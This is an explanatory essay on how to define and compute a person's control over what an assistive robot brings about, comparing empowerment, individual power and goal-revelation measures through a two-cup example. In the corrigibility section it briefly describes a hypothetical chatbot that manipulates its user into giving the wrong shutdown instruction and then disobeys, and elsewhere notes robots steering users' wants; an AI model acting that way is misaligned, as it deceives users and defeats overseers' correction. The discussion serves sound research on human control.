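# Keeping a person in control of what a robot brings about

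## What it means to control what a robot brings about

Human–robot interaction is the part of robotics that deals with machines working beside people or on their behalf, such as arms that feed people who cannot feed themselves, cars that drive themselves on some stretches of road, and manipulators guided by joystick. Older machines mostly copied the operator's hand movements. Many newer ones watch the person, estimate what they want, and act on the estimate. This saves the user effort, but it also means that a robot can competently carry out a task the user never wanted, and that someone can work the controls all day without deciding much about what the robot does.

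For a robot of this sort, controllability is the degree to which a person's actions determine the outcome of the interaction in line with what that person wants. The outcome is the state of the world at the end, such as a particular cup standing on the table, and does not include the robot's movements on the way. Control over movements does not guarantee control over outcomes. A user who steers every joint of an arm by hand controls all its movements but may never get the cup to the table, because the steering is too hard. If the robot instead delivers a cup when the user glances at it, the user gets the chosen outcome without controlling the path. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (Chin, Chiodo and colleagues, 2026) makes a similar point about control in general with the example of a farmer who brings in a great harvest but stays hungry because they cannot cook.

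A goal is an outcome that someone wants, or a set of outcomes any of which would satisfy them. A cue is anything a person does that the robot can use as evidence of the goal, such as a command, a push on a joystick, a shove on the robot's arm, a glance or a pause. A policy is the rule by which an agent, whether a person or a robot, chooses its action from what it has observed. Carey and Everitt (2023), in *Human Control*, write it as a function that takes the information available at each decision and returns a choice. Responsiveness is how much the robot's behaviour changes when the person's cues change.

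### Controllability in engineering

"Controllability" comes from control engineering, where it has an exact definition that does not mention people. *Control Principles of Complex Networks* (Liu and Barabási, 2015) gives this definition, which goes back to Rudolf Kalman's work in the 1960s: a system is controllable if some input can drive it from any initial state to any desired final state in finite time. The paper's examples are a rocket, whose input is thrust and whose state includes altitude and velocity, and a stick balanced on a palm.

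A linear system can be written as ẋ = Ax + Bu, where x lists the N numbers that describe the state, u is the input, A describes how the parts of the system act on one another, and B describes where the input enters. The system is controllable exactly when the columns of the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on up to Aᴺ⁻¹B together span N independent directions. B holds the directions in which the input pushes the state immediately, and AB holds those into which the push spreads next. If all the matrices together miss some direction, no input can move the state that way. A stick balanced on a hand is controllable by this test. When it is nearly upright, two numbers describe its state, the sideways position of its tip and the tip's speed. Moving the hand changes the speed directly and the position through the speed, which gives the two independent directions required.

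Another example from the same review is more relevant to robots because it shows that a system can respond to every input and still be unable to reach most outcomes. In a network of three nodes, one input drives a hub, which drives the two outer nodes. The input moves all three, but the outer nodes always move in fixed proportion to each other, so the network's state can never leave a certain plane. An operator could not set one outer node high and the other low. Adding a second input to either outer node fixes this.

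Kalman's condition concerns what an input could do, so Liu and Barabási call controllability a prerequisite of control. A system can meet the condition even if no one wants to reach a given state, knows which input leads there, or can produce that input with a shaky hand.

### A second decision-maker in between

In the engineer's picture, the input goes straight into the system. With a modern robot, it goes into the robot's policy, which determines what reaches the motors. *Invariant and controlled invariant subspaces*, a course chapter from the Swedish technical university KTH, contains the simplest formal version of this arrangement, though it is about linear systems and does not involve a person. The motor command is u = Fx + Gv, where Fx is the controller's own response to the state x, v is a signal from outside, and G determines how that signal enters the command. Here, v can represent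 the person's joystick input.

If G is the identity matrix, the signal passes unaltered and v can reach every state that u could have reached without a controller, but if G is zero, v can reach nothing. KTH notes that these are the only two possibilities when there is a single input and a single output. The motors, the arm and the table are the same in both cases, so a system that passes Kalman's test can still leave its user with no control. When G is the identity, the automatic part F can be as active as its designer likes without shrinking the set of reachable states, so in principle assistance need not reduce the user's control. In practice, users may have to work out what F is going to do and compensate for it to get where they want, and most people can't.

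In shared autonomy, as the term is usually used, a person's input and the robot's own plan jointly determine the motion. *Aligning Learning with Communication in Shared Autonomy* (2024) describes a version in which the robot holds a belief about the person's goal. Because that belief may be wrong, the robot blends the person's commanded action with its own assistive action, using a weight between 0 and 1. The rule that sets the weight is called arbitration. When the robot's action gets all the weight, the joystick has no effect on the motion, just as v has no effect when G is zero.

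The engineer's picture also leaves out the robot's influence on the person. *A Unified Framework for Robots that Influence Humans over Long-Term Interaction* (2025) treats this influence as inevitable. A driver may start to leave more space when an autonomous car keeps merging aggressively in front of them, and may become aggressive around a car that always yields. Xu (2026), in *Human-Centered Artificial Intelligence (HCAI)*, lists the change from one-way to two-way interaction among the main differences between AI systems and older automation. This matters for control because a robot can make outcomes match people's wishes either by getting them what they want or by leading them to want what they were going to get.

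### Two cups and three robots

A small example lets us put numbers on these distinctions. A robot arm can fetch cup A or cup B. The person pushes a joystick left to ask for A and right to ask for B. The sensor reads a push in either direction correctly 80% of the time. The arm can follow one of three policies. The fixed robot always fetches A. The responsive robot fetches the cup that the reading indicates. The swapped robot fetches the other cup.

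| Robot | Chance that someone who wants A gets A | Chance that someone who wants B gets B | Share satisfied if 95% want A | Share satisfied if 50% want A |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 1 | 0 | 95% | 50% |
| Responsive | 0.8 | 0.8 | 80% | 80% |
| Swapped | 0.2 | 0.2 | 20% | 20% |

In a population where 95% of people want A, the fixed robot satisfies 95% of them and the responsive robot 80%. Only the responsive robot lets the person decide, but ranking the two by satisfaction or task success would favor the fixed one. The fixed robot's joystick has no effect on what it does, and it scores well only because most people want A.

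A robot that reasons correctly about its user can end up behaving like the fixed robot, even if nobody intended it. The probability a robot gives to a goal before it sees a cue is its prior, and the probability after the cue is its posterior. Suppose the robot's prior for A is 0.95, which matches the population exactly, and the sensor reads "right". The probability that a user wants A and the sensor reads "right" is 0.95 × 0.2 = 0.19, and the corresponding probability for B is 0.05 × 0.8 = 0.04. The posterior for A is 0.19 divided by 0.23, or about 0.83. A robot that fetches the more probable cup will therefore fetch A even after this reading, and so after every reading, as the fixed robot does. The robot is not overconfident, because 0.83 is the probability the evidence supports. With a prior of one half, the same robot would follow the sensor and behave like the responsive one. The behaviour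 switches when 80% of people want A, because the prior then favours A exactly as strongly as a reading of "right" favours B.

If the cups hold tea and coffee and the arm serves each stranger once, I think always serving A is better, because 95% of people get the drink they want, compared with 80% for the responsive robot. Insisting on the responsive robot would leave fifteen more people in a hundred without their drink for the sake of a principle. But when the arm always serves A, the five people in a hundred who want B never get it, however hard they push, and the arm does not respond when someone who has liked A for years changes their mind. The 95% also depends on the survey being accurate, whereas the responsive robot's 80% holds whatever people want. A better sensor would narrow the gap, and above 95% accuracy the responsive robot would satisfy more people too.

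The swapped robot shows that the control a person could exercise can differ from the control they do exercise. Someone who trusts the labels on the joystick gets the cup they want one time in five, which is worse than tossing a coin. Someone who has noticed the swap pushes the opposite way and gets it four times in five, just as with the responsive robot. Measured in bits, the joystick carries the same amount of information in both robots, but a person's actual policy may not make use of it. Any claim that a robot "gives people control" therefore depends on what one assumes those people know. A measure that assumes a perfectly informed user will give the swapped robot a perfect score even when nearly everyone using it fails to get the cup they want.

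### Actual control and felt control

Psychologists also have an objective notion of control. *Internality and the internalisation of failure* defines the controllability of an environment as the extent to which available actions lead to desired outcomes adequately quickly, reliably and cheaply. Including speed and cost is useful because a robot arm that brings the right cup only after forty corrections gives its user poor control. Perceived control is a belief about controllability, so it can be false. *A Reward-Based Framework of Perceived Control* defines it as the belief in one's ability to exert control over events in order to gain rewards and avoid punishments.

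To show that a belief in control is false, an experimenter needs to know how much control the person really has. *Using Mobile Phones to Examine and Enhance Perceptions of Control* explains that such demonstrations have so far come from laboratories because actual control is almost never known and adjustable elsewhere. In laboratory tasks on contingency, meaning the dependence of an outcome on an action, experimenters measure control from four frequencies: how often the outcome follows an action, how often it fails to follow, and the same two counts when the person does nothing. The same method applies to the cups if we compare left pushes with right pushes. With the responsive robot, A arrives after 80% of left pushes and 20% of right pushes, a difference of 0.6. The difference is −0.6 with the swapped robot and zero with the fixed robot.

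A user who wants A and has the fixed robot sees only half of these data. They push left and get A every time, so they never learn that pushing right would have had the same result. With the responsive robot, they would have failed to get A about once in every five attempts. Most users may well feel more in control of the fixed robot, even though it ignores their input, and a satisfied user has no particular reason to test whether pushing right changes the result.

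It is harder to tell who is responsible for an outcome when others are also acting. Participants in *Neurocomputational mechanism of controllability inference under a multi-agent setting* had to judge who controlled the outcome while other people were also making choices. They were right 59.5% of the time, reliably above chance but by less than ten percentage points. The study involved other people rather than robots, so the exact figure may not apply to robots, but it suggests that users' own reports are weak evidence of whether a helpful machine is following their choices.

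Feeling in control still matters in its own right. *Sense of control buffers against stress* used a task that was technically controllable throughout and varied its difficulty to change how much control people felt. The link between felt control and stress remained after a statistical correction for how often participants won. The feeling also doesn't depend on giving commands. Participants in *Control Without Control* (2026) used assistive robots that adapted to them, and in most of the relevant comments they linked a sense of control to the robot seeming to respond to what they were doing.

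### Rival definitions

Not everyone who writes about control means the person's influence on outcomes. Chin and colleagues come closest to that meaning. They complain that the literature on losing control of AI seldom explains what control is. They define people as being in control when they can choose realistic goals and reliably reach them, provided that the goals are "not a foregone conclusion". This condition excludes cases like the sunrise, which comes reliably every day without anyone controlling it. Under this definition, the user of the fixed robot isn't in control either, because getting A is a foregone conclusion and getting B is unattainable. Chin and colleagues leave the required level of reliability to context, so the definition doesn't settle whether 80% is enough.

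Their account is wider than controllability in one respect, because it includes setting goals. On their view, a person whom a machine has talked out of wanting B has lost something, even if they promptly get A. The social theorists Watson and Brezovec, whom Chin and colleagues discuss, oppose the account. They hold that outsiders can perturb a complex system, such as a political system, but never command it. Chin and colleagues reply that observing a system and intervening so that it reliably moves towards desired outcomes is enough to count as control, though an imperfect kind. The dispute matters little for a robot arm, but it matters more when a robot is also shaping its user.

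Work on human-centred AI, a design movement that wants AI to augment people rather than replace them, emphasises human authority. Its adherents disagree over whether an AI system should be a tool or a teammate, and critics of the teammate idea fear that it will erode human oversight. Xu accepts collaboration if people keep leadership and ultimate authority. In *Human-controllable AI*, Liu and Xu (2025) say this authority includes defining the system's aims and being able to reject or alter its outputs in crucial choices. They recognise that a right to reject outputs may have no real effect, and add that human choices must actually shape the outcome. For example, if a physician disputes a diagnostic program's conclusion, the program must let the physician change it, and the changed result must take effect.

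Authority and controllability are still different. Liu and Xu would allocate authority by risk, with full machine autonomy for routine low-risk tasks, human supervision for moderate-risk ones, and only a supporting role for AI where stakes are high. A drinks-fetching arm would presumably count as low-risk, so the fixed robot would be acceptable under their scheme. Controllability describes how much the person determines, whatever the risk, but not how much they should determine.

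Corrigibility, which is closely related to authority, means accepting correction and shutdown without resisting them or manipulating the person who decides. Carey and Everitt quote the fuller 2015 definition by Soares and colleagues, under which a corrigible agent also tends to repair broken safety measures and preserves its programmers' ability to correct it. A fixed robot with a working stop button can be perfectly corrigible, but the button adds only one outcome to the user's choices, no cup at all, and makes B no easier to get. Conversely, an arm might follow every joystick reading and ignore all attempts to switch it off.

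Carey and Everitt describe a chatbot that manipulates its user into giving the wrong instruction about whether to shut down, then does the opposite. Because the chatbot has worked out what the user values, it shuts down whenever it should, even though it disobeys the user every time. Carey and Everitt distinguish between serving a person by following their informed instructions and serving them by knowing what they want without instructions, and this chatbot does only the second.

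The third tradition began with weapons. According to Liu and Xu, the campaigning organisation Article 36 introduced the phrase "meaningful human control" in a 2013 report on autonomy in British weapon systems, and the phrase spread through United Nations debates without an agreed definition. In *Meaningful Human Control over Autonomous Systems*, Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven (2018) try to define it philosophically. They point out that having a human "in the loop" is not enough, since the human may have too little information or too few options, as when the job is to press a button whenever a light comes on. They want a form of control that can ground moral responsibility, and they adapt it from Fischer and Ravizza's theory of when people are responsible for their own actions.

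Two conditions result. Tracing requires that the outcome can be followed back to at least one human in the chain of design and operation who properly understands the system, as a drunk driver's crash can be traced back to the decision to drink. Tracking requires the system to respond to the relevant human reasons and the relevant facts. The test for tracking comes from Robert Nozick's theory of knowledge and depends on what would have happened if circumstances had been different. For example, a classifier that separates wolves from huskies without error may be relying on the snow in the background of the wolf pictures, which has nothing to do with whether the animal is a wolf. If so, it would label a husky in the snow as a wolf.

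The fixed robot fails in the same way. It brings 95% of its users the right cup, but it would have brought them A even if they had wanted the other one. Santoni de Sio and van den Hoven say that neither efficiency nor even success at morally worthy goals makes up for a failure of tracking. They allow for imperfect systems if someone sets a reasonable threshold of reliability for the purpose, so the responsive robot, at 80%, could pass or fail depending on what is in the cups. Mecacci and Santoni de Sio later worked on turning the tracking condition into design requirements in *Meaningful human control as reason-responsiveness*, with cars that switch between human and automatic driving as their example.

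Of the rival accounts, this one has the most in common with controllability, since both depend on whether a different wish would have led to a different result. But the tracking condition concerns moral reasons that are relevant in the circumstances, and these need not be the reasons of the person at the joystick. They can also be those of designers, programmers, legislators or policy-makers. Suppose cup B holds something that would harm a particular patient, so a hospital sets the arm to fetch only A and is ready to change the setting when the patient recovers. The arm tracks the hospital's reasons and may well be under meaningful human control, even though the patient pushes the joystick to the right and gets A every time.

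## Choosing a measure of control and computing it

With two cups, two success rates fully describe a person's control. They are 1 and 0 for the fixed robot, and 0.8 and 0.8 for the responsive one. A robot in a real kitchen can bring about thousands of outcomes, so a designer comparing two versions of it has to condense thousands of success rates into one score. Some scores measure how much a person's actions can change what happens, without considering goals. Others add up the person's chances of attaining each goal they might have, taken from a list. Even in the two-cup example, these approaches rank the three robots differently.

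### Empowerment

Most work that leaves goals out goes back to Klyubin, Polani and Nehaniv (2005), in *Empowerment*. They wanted a measure that would apply to any body with sensors and motors, so that designers would not have to invent and adjust a new utility function for each case. Their measure, empowerment, is the channel capacity from an agent's actions to what the agent senses later. A channel, in information theory, is anything that turns an input into an output with some chance of error. Its capacity is the most information that the output can carry about the input. For a single step, the formula is

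𝔈 = max over p(a) of I(A; S′)

where A is the action, S′ is the later sensor state, and p(a) is the set of probabilities with which the agent picks its actions. I(A; S′) is the mutual information, the amount by which knowing the action reduces uncertainty about the later state. Uncertainty in bits is −Σ p log₂ p, summed over the possible outcomes. It comes to 1 bit for a fair coin and 0 for a certainty.

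With the responsive robot, if the person pushes left and right equally often, cups A and B arrive equally often, so an onlooker who has not seen the push has 1 bit of uncertainty about the cup. Once the onlooker knows the push, the odds are 80 to 20, and the remaining uncertainty is −0.8 log₂ 0.8 − 0.2 log₂ 0.2, or about 0.72 bits. The difference is 0.28 bits, and no other mixture of pushes gives more, so empowerment is 0.28 bits. With the fixed robot there is no uncertainty to reduce, so empowerment is 0. With the swapped robot the 80 to 20 odds are reversed, and empowerment is again 0.28 bits.

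The even mixture of pushes serves only to find the maximum. A person who wants A pushes left every time, so their pushes carry no information, but they still have 0.28 bits of empowerment because they could have pushed right. The survey *Empowerment* (2013), by Salge, Glackin and Polani, stresses that the measure concerns only what an agent could do to the world. This suits controllability, which also depends on what would have happened if the person had wanted something else. It also means the score is the same whether 95% of users want A or half of them do.

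There is some evidence that empowerment matters to people. *Empowerment As Replacement for the Three Laws of Robotics* (Salge and Polani, 2017) describes a 2013 study by Trendafilov and Murray-Smith in which people doing a control task associated low empowerment with frustration and performed better where their empowerment was high.

The Blahut–Arimoto algorithm is a standard way to compute the capacity when there are only a few actions and outcomes. It starts by weighting all actions equally, measures how far each action's outcomes differ from the average, shifts weight towards the actions that differ most, and repeats until the weights settle. Longer horizons are much harder because every sequence of actions counts as a separate input, so five actions over ten steps give nearly ten million inputs. Salge and Polani list several shortcuts. One extends only the most distinctive sequences,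 another samples sequences at random, and a third trains neural networks to estimate the capacity. Random sampling works well only if states are discrete and the same action always has the same result.

For quantities that vary continuously, such as joint angles and hand positions, the usual shortcut is to treat the system as linear for a short stretch of time. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) calculates how sensitive the later state is to each small input along the path the system would follow if left alone. It then adds sensor noise, without which the capacity would be infinite. Finally, it uses a method called water-filling to divide a limited amount of input power among the directions in which the state can move, giving more to those where an input shows up most clearly above the noise.

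For a discrete-time linear system, the sensitivities are the matrices B, AB, A²B and so on from Kalman's test. A direction that no input can reach adds nothing to the capacity, and one that only a very large input can reach adds very little. Empowerment therefore measures the degree of control, while Kalman's test only determines whether the system is controllable.

Most of these methods need a forward model, which predicts the results of each action. To compute a person's empowerment, a robot must also recognise the person and know what they can do and perceive. Errors in the model lower the computed empowerment in the same way as real randomness. A robot that has not yet learned how a joystick works will compute a low empowerment for the person holding it, even if the joystick works perfectly.

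### Three channels between a person and a robot

Salge and Polani wanted robots to protect people, obey them and preserve themselves, roughly as Isaac Asimov's fictional Three Laws of Robotics require, without having to understand a word like "harm". A person and a robot sharing a room each have a set of actions and a set of sensors, and Salge and Polani use three of the possible channels between these actions and sensors.

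Robot empowerment is the channel capacity from the robot's actions to its sensors. It falls to zero when the robot breaks down, so a robot that maximises it tends to keep itself in working order. Human empowerment is the channel capacity from the person's actions to the person's senses, with the robot counted as part of the surroundings. In one simulation, a laser beam blocks the person's way but doesn't harm the robot. The person's empowerment is highest when the robot stands in the beam and shields them, and low when the robot stands so close that it gets in their way.

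Neither the robot's own empowerment nor the person's keeps the robot near the person it serves. The robot's own empowerment drops around people whose movements it cannot predict, so a robot maximizing it has reason to avoid them. Once the robot is far enough away, its exact position makes no difference to the person's options, so maximizing the person's empowerment does not bring it back.

Human-to-robot transfer empowerment fills this gap. It is the capacity from the person's actions to the robot's sensors,

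𝔈(H→R) = max over p(a_H) of I(A_H; S_R′)

where A_H is the person's action and S_R′ is what the robot senses later. If nothing the person does can affect what the robot senses, the score is zero, so a robot that maximises it has to stay where the person can influence it. Salge and Polani call this operational proximity, since it need not mean being physically close. One simulated robot switches itself off when the person comes within a set distance. Transfer empowerment is higher in a ring around the person at about that distance, because there a step forwards or backwards determines whether the robot stops. Another robot copies the person's movements whenever it can see them. Its score is high wherever it has a clear line of sight and is outside the shutdown distance, even far across the room.

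The same formula explains why such a robot reacts predictably. Mutual information is the uncertainty about what the robot will sense, minus the uncertainty that remains once the person's action is known. If the robot approaches on some days and retreats on others in response to the same wave, more uncertainty remains and the mutual information falls. It also falls if the robot responds the same way to a wave and a nod, because what it will sense is less uncertain to begin with. Mutual information is highest when different gestures reliably produce different reactions.

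Salge and Polani also considered the opposite channel, from the robot's actions to the person's senses, which can likewise make a robot follow someone around. They prefer the human-to-robot channel for two reasons. First, the robot can improve that channel by adjusting its own reactions, whereas the opposite one depends partly on the person's reactions, and people should not have to adapt for the robot's benefit. Second, two agents cannot both have full control of the same thing. In the shutdown simulation, the robot's empowerment begins to drop in exactly the ring where the person's influence over it rises. A robot that maximised its influence on a person would have an incentive to take control away from that person.

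In the cup example, transfer empowerment depends on which of the robot's sensors count. If only a camera pointed at the table counts, transfer empowerment is 0 for the fixed robot and 0.28 bits for the other two. If the robot's joystick sensor counts too, the fixed robot also scores 0.28 bits, although it ignores the joystick reading and always fetches A. A designer who wants to measure control over outcomes should therefore leave out signals that merely reach the robot. The arm's own empowerment does not distinguish the three policies, because it is 1 bit under all of them if the arm can reliably fetch either cup.

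Transfer empowerment also does not depend on which reaction goes with which gesture. Salge and Polani accept this because people can learn an arbitrary code as long as the robot uses it consistently. But learning the code takes patience and time to experiment, so consistency alone does not help someone who pushes a joystick once and gets the wrong cup.

### Capability and individual power

Heitzig and Potham (2026), in *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI*, object that channel capacity has no clear interpretation in terms of attaining goals. In their alternative, a goal g is a set of states, and the robot considers many goals the person might have without guessing which one they actually have. It does need a model of how the person would act if they had each goal. From that model it computes goal-attainment capability, C(s, g), for each state s:

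- C is 1 if s already satisfies the goal.
- C is 0 if the interaction has ended without satisfying it.
- Otherwise C is γ times the average of C over the possible next states, where γ is a discount factor between 0 and 1.

Working backwards from the final states gives the probability that the person would reach the goal, discounted for delay. With γ at 0.99, a cup certain to arrive after forty steps has a capability of 0.99⁴⁰, or about 0.67. Slow control therefore counts for less than fast control, in keeping with the psychologists' definition of a controllable environment. Heitzig and Potham derive the general shape of this rule from axioms, but say they then picked the simplest formula that fits.

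Individual power combines the capabilities into one number of bits:

I(s) = log₂ Σ C(s, g)^ζ

The sum runs over all possible goals, and the parameter ζ (zeta) determines how much reliability matters. Someone who can attain any one of k goals with certainty has log₂ k bits, whatever the value of ζ.

Heitzig and Potham derive this formula from seven axioms. Four are fairly mild and require that relabelling the goals changes nothing, that greater capability for any goal raises the score smoothly, that a goal equally attainable in two states does not affect which state ranks higher, and that adding an unattainable goal has no effect. Together, these four axioms imply that the score depends on a sum of the form Σ f(C), with f(0) = 0.

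The fifth axiom favours reliability. It requires power to increase when some capability is shifted from a less attainable goal to a more attainable one, so f must curve upwards. The sixth requires the ranking of states to stay the same when every capability is discounted by the same factor. Only power functions, C^ζ, satisfy this, and they curve upwards only if ζ is greater than 1. The last axiom requires power to add up across independent games, which produces the logarithm.

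Setting ζ above 1 reflects a value judgement about reliability. *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power* (Heitzig and Potham, 2025), which presents an earlier version of the theory, illustrates this by comparing a choice between two certain outcomes with a choice between two coin tosses. The two certain outcomes give a sum of 2 × 1^ζ = 2. The two coin tosses, with four different results between them, give 4 × (½)^ζ, which is also 2 if ζ is 1 but only 1 if ζ is 2. With ζ = 2, a person has 1 bit of power when choosing between the certain outcomes and none when choosing between the coin tosses.

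The axioms don't fix ζ any further. Heitzig and Potham favour 2, mainly because of symmetry. With k goals, a person who can bring about any of them for certain scores log₂ k. A person who gets one at random whatever they do scores −log₂ k if ζ is 2, and one who always gets the same outcome scores 0. Heitzig and Potham interpret these three cases as the person having all the power, nature having all of it, and neither having any. The symmetry makes the scale easier to read, but it is weak support for choosing 2, since the value of ζ can change which robot ranks higher, as the cups show.

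If we ignore delay, the capability for each cup is its success rate. At ζ = 2, the fixed robot scores log₂(1² + 0²) = 0, the responsive robot log₂(0.8² + 0.8²) ≈ 0.36, and the swapped robot log₂(0.2² + 0.2²) ≈ −3.64.

| Robot and user | Empowerment (bits) | Individual power at ζ = 2 (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed | 0 | 0 |
| Responsive | 0.28 | 0.36 |
| Swapped, user trusts the labels | 0.28 | −3.64 |
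| Swapped, user pushes the other way | 0.28 | 0.36 |

The large negative number comes partly from having only the two cups as goals. Heitzig and Potham's set-up requires every state to satisfy at least one goal, which keeps the score from falling below zero. If "things as they are now" counts as a third goal, already attained at the start, the scores for the first three rows become 1, 1.19 and 0.11, and the order stays the same.

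### How the scores misjudge the cups

Empowerment is the same for the swapped robot and the responsive one, because the formula measures how strongly the cup depends on the push, but not which cup the person wanted. For the swapped robot, the score of 0.28 bits is fair only if the user has discovered the swap.

The swapped robot scores very low on individual power only because the calculation assumes that the user trusts the labels. If the user instead reverses their push in a fraction r of attempts, the capability for each cup is 0.2 + 0.6r. The score is then −1 at r = ½, and it exceeds the fixed robot's score of 0 only when r is above about 85%.

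Users might work out quite quickly that the joystick is swapped. If someone considers only two possibilities, that the joystick works as labelled or that it is swapped, each wrong cup is four times as likely if it is swapped. Three wrong cups in a row therefore favour a swap by 64 to 1. Heitzig and Potham's framework can represent this kind of learning, because the modelled person's behaviour can depend on the state of the world, which can include what the robot did before. But someone has to supply the model of the person, and the same robot's score ranges from −3.64 to 0.36 depending on the model.

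Even the responsive robot's score depends heavily on how the person is modelled. In the 2025 version, the modelled person plans as if the robot will take the worst action it has not publicly ruled out. If the arm has not committed to what a push means, this person expects a bad result from either push and, habits aside, has no reason to choose one over the other. They push at random and get the cup they want half the time, so the responsive robot scores −1 instead of 0.36. A binding label on the joystick would restore the score to 0.36. Heitzig and Potham say they made this assumption to give the robot a reason to make commitments, not because it is realistic. A designer who wants to measure how much control real users have would need a model fitted to those users.

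Individual power has another defect. It can rank a responsive robot below one whose joystick does nothing, even when the model of the person is perfect. If the responsive robot's sensor is right with probability q, the robot scores log₂(2q²), which is above the fixed robot's 0 only if q is greater than 1/√2, or about 71%. With a sensor that is right 70% of the time, the responsive robot scores −0.03.

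This result comes from the reliability axiom. Moving 0.3 of capability from cup B to cup A changes their success rates from 0.7 each to 1 for A and 0.4 for B, which raises the sum of squares from 0.98 to 1.16. Removing the remaining 0.4 from B lowers the sum to 1, which is still above 0.98. A higher ζ raises the threshold, and once ζ exceeds about 3.1, even the responsive robot with its 80% sensor scores lower than the fixed one. At ζ = 1, the responsive robot would score higher with any sensor that is right more than half the time, but the reliability axiom rules out that value.

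As a measure of controllability, Heitzig and Potham's score puts the two robots in the wrong order, because nothing the fixed robot's user does can affect which cup arrives. They could reply that the score is a net amount, in which the power of chance counts against the person's, and that chance determines a good deal with a 70% sensor. That is a reasonable way to think about power, but it doesn't correct the order for controllability.

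### How the measures bound one another

Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig (2026), in *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power*, connect the two approaches through a quantity they call goal revelation. This is the mutual information between the person's goal, G, and the sequence of states that follows, ξ. It measures how much an observer who watched only what happened would learn about what the person was trying to get. They prove that

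B ≤ I(G; ξ) ≤ I(A → ξ) ≤ 𝔈

The attainment floor is at most goal revelation, which is at most realised influence, which is at most empowerment. Realised influence is the information that the person's actual behaviour sends into the world. The arrow marks it as directed information, which counts at each step only what the actions so far convey about the next state. Empowerment here covers the whole sequence of states and is defined so that the person can react to events as they happen.

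The attainment floor, B, comes from individual power. Suppose that there are N equally likely goals and that no sequence of states satisfies two of them. An observer can guess that the person wanted whichever goal was attained, and this guess is right at least as often as people attain their goals. The average success rate is at least c = 2^I/N. A classical result called Fano's inequality limits how much uncertainty can remain when someone guesses correctly that often, and it gives

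B = log₂ N − h(1 − c) − (1 − c) log₂(N − 1)

where h(x) is the uncertainty of a coin that lands heads with probability x. The floor is 0 if c is no better than random guessing.

The other two inequalities are more intuitive. The goal can affect the world only through what the person does, so the outcome cannot contain more information about the goal than the actions transmit. Empowerment is a maximum over many behaviours, including the person's actual behaviour, so the actual behaviour cannot transmit more than that maximum.

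According to the paper, the language model Claude carried out the derivations and drafted the text under one author's direction. But the chain rests on standard theorems, and the cup example is an easy way to check it. When equal numbers of users want A and B and ζ = 1, all four quantities are 0 for the fixed robot and 0.28 bits for the responsive one. For the swapped robot with a trusting user, the floor is 0 and the other three are 0.28 bits. Raising ζ to 2 lowers the responsive robot's floor to about 0.06 bits, because squaring the success rates makes c smaller than the true success rate.

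Goal revelation, unlike empowerment, depends on what the users want. If 95% of them want A, an observer who sees which cup arrives learns little they could not have guessed. Revelation for the responsive robot then drops to about 0.06 bits, while its empowerment stays at 0.28 bits. A low revelation score may therefore mean only that most users want the same thing.

It can also be low because of the controls. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues divide the uncertainty that remains about the goal into two parts. Aliasing occurs when people with different goals behave in the same way. If the arm could fetch a hundred drinks but the joystick had only two directions, no outcome could give more than 1 bit of information about which drink someone wanted. Ambiguity occurs when different behaviours lead to the same results, as when a faulty sensor mixes up left and right. A designer can reduce aliasing by adding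 commands or improving the instructions, and ambiguity by using a better sensor or a more dependable arm.

### Two counterexamples

Because the inequalities run in only one direction, a high attainment score guarantees some revelation, influence and empowerment, but high empowerment does not guarantee any attainment. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues demonstrate this with a person who wants to enter one of four rooms within three time steps. A board of seven switches has no bearing on the person's goals. The robot can either unlock the rooms and freeze the switches, or lock the rooms and free the switches.

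With the switches free, the person can flip one of the seven or wait at each of three steps, which gives 8³ = 512 distinguishable sequences, or 9 bits of empowerment. With the rooms unlocked, the person can enter any of four rooms at any of three times or stay outside throughout, which gives 13 sequences, or about 3.70 bits. Empowerment is therefore 5.3 bits higher with the switches free, even though the person then cannot enter any room, while unlocking the rooms always lets them enter the one they want. Adding more switches or more time can make the gap arbitrarily large.

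Adding a reliable light switch to the fixed robot's case shows the same thing in the cup example. The switch raises the user's empowerment from 0 to 1 bit, more than three times what the responsive robot offers, but the user still can't get cup B.

A designer can measure empowerment over only some parts of the world's state. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups*, for example, includes a matrix that selects which parts an agent seeks to control. If the matrix selects only the person's location, the switches no longer add to the person's empowerment. But to choose that matrix, the designer has to know that the person cares about rooms and not about switches, so empowerment then also depends on a judgement about goals.

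The other counterexample shows that goal revelation can stay the same when a person loses control. An interface serves two goals. It delivers the pursued goal 90% of the time and otherwise fails in a way that looks the same for both goals, so goal revelation is 0.9 bits. If the interface is scrambled so that pursuing either goal produces what pursuing the other used to produce, an observer who knows about the scrambling can still work out the person's goal equally well from the outcome. Revelation stays at 0.9 bits, but the person's chance of getting what they want falls from 0.9 to 0, and the attainment floor falls from 0.531 bits to 0.

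This is a more extreme version of the swapped robot, whose users still get the right cup by accident one time in five. The proof covers any number of goals and any statistic that stays the same when the goals' labels are swapped, so refining mutual information alone would not solve the problem. Reddy, Levine and Dragan had already pointed out in 2022, as Ruiz-Serra and colleagues note, that randomly reassigning the keys of an assistive interface leaves the information from commands to results unchanged. The remedy Reddy and colleagues proposed assumed that people give noisier commands when an interface is unintuitive, so that the noise would reveal a bad layout. A measure of attainment doesn't need that assumption, but it does need a record or a model of what people do when they want each thing.

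Any guarantee that people can get what they want must therefore come from attainment. That guarantee covers the modelled person and extends to real users only as far as the model is accurate. It also covers only the goals on the list. If the list omits "bring me both cups", a robot can make that goal impossible without lowering any of the scores that count goals. Some researchers have trained robots to maximise these quantities, but Ruiz-Serra and colleagues do not claim that this would be safe for any of them. They also derive a second floor that a monitoring team could estimate from usage logs.

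### Agreement in random environments

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues generated 1,000 random environments with 50 states each to test how often the measures disagree, since counterexamples show only that they can. In every state, a simulated person chose one of eight actions, which led to one of five outcomes with randomly drawn probabilities. Each outcome was a possible goal, and the person always took the action most likely to produce the one they wanted.

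The inequalities held in all 50,000 states, as they must if the proofs are right. On average, empowerment was 0.585 bits, revelation 0.497 and the attainment floor 0.274. In 57.8% of environments, the state with the highest empowerment also had the highest revelation. In 41.8%, the state with the highest revelation also had the highest attainment floor.

Ruiz-Serra and colleagues understate this agreement by comparing it to a coin flip. Two unrelated rankings of fifty states would pick the same best state only 2% of the time. The disagreements were also mostly small. On average, the state with the highest floor was at the 96.4th percentile for revelation, and the state with the highest revelation was at the 98.3rd percentile for empowerment. In these environments, a designer who substituted one measure for another would usually still have chosen a state close to the best.

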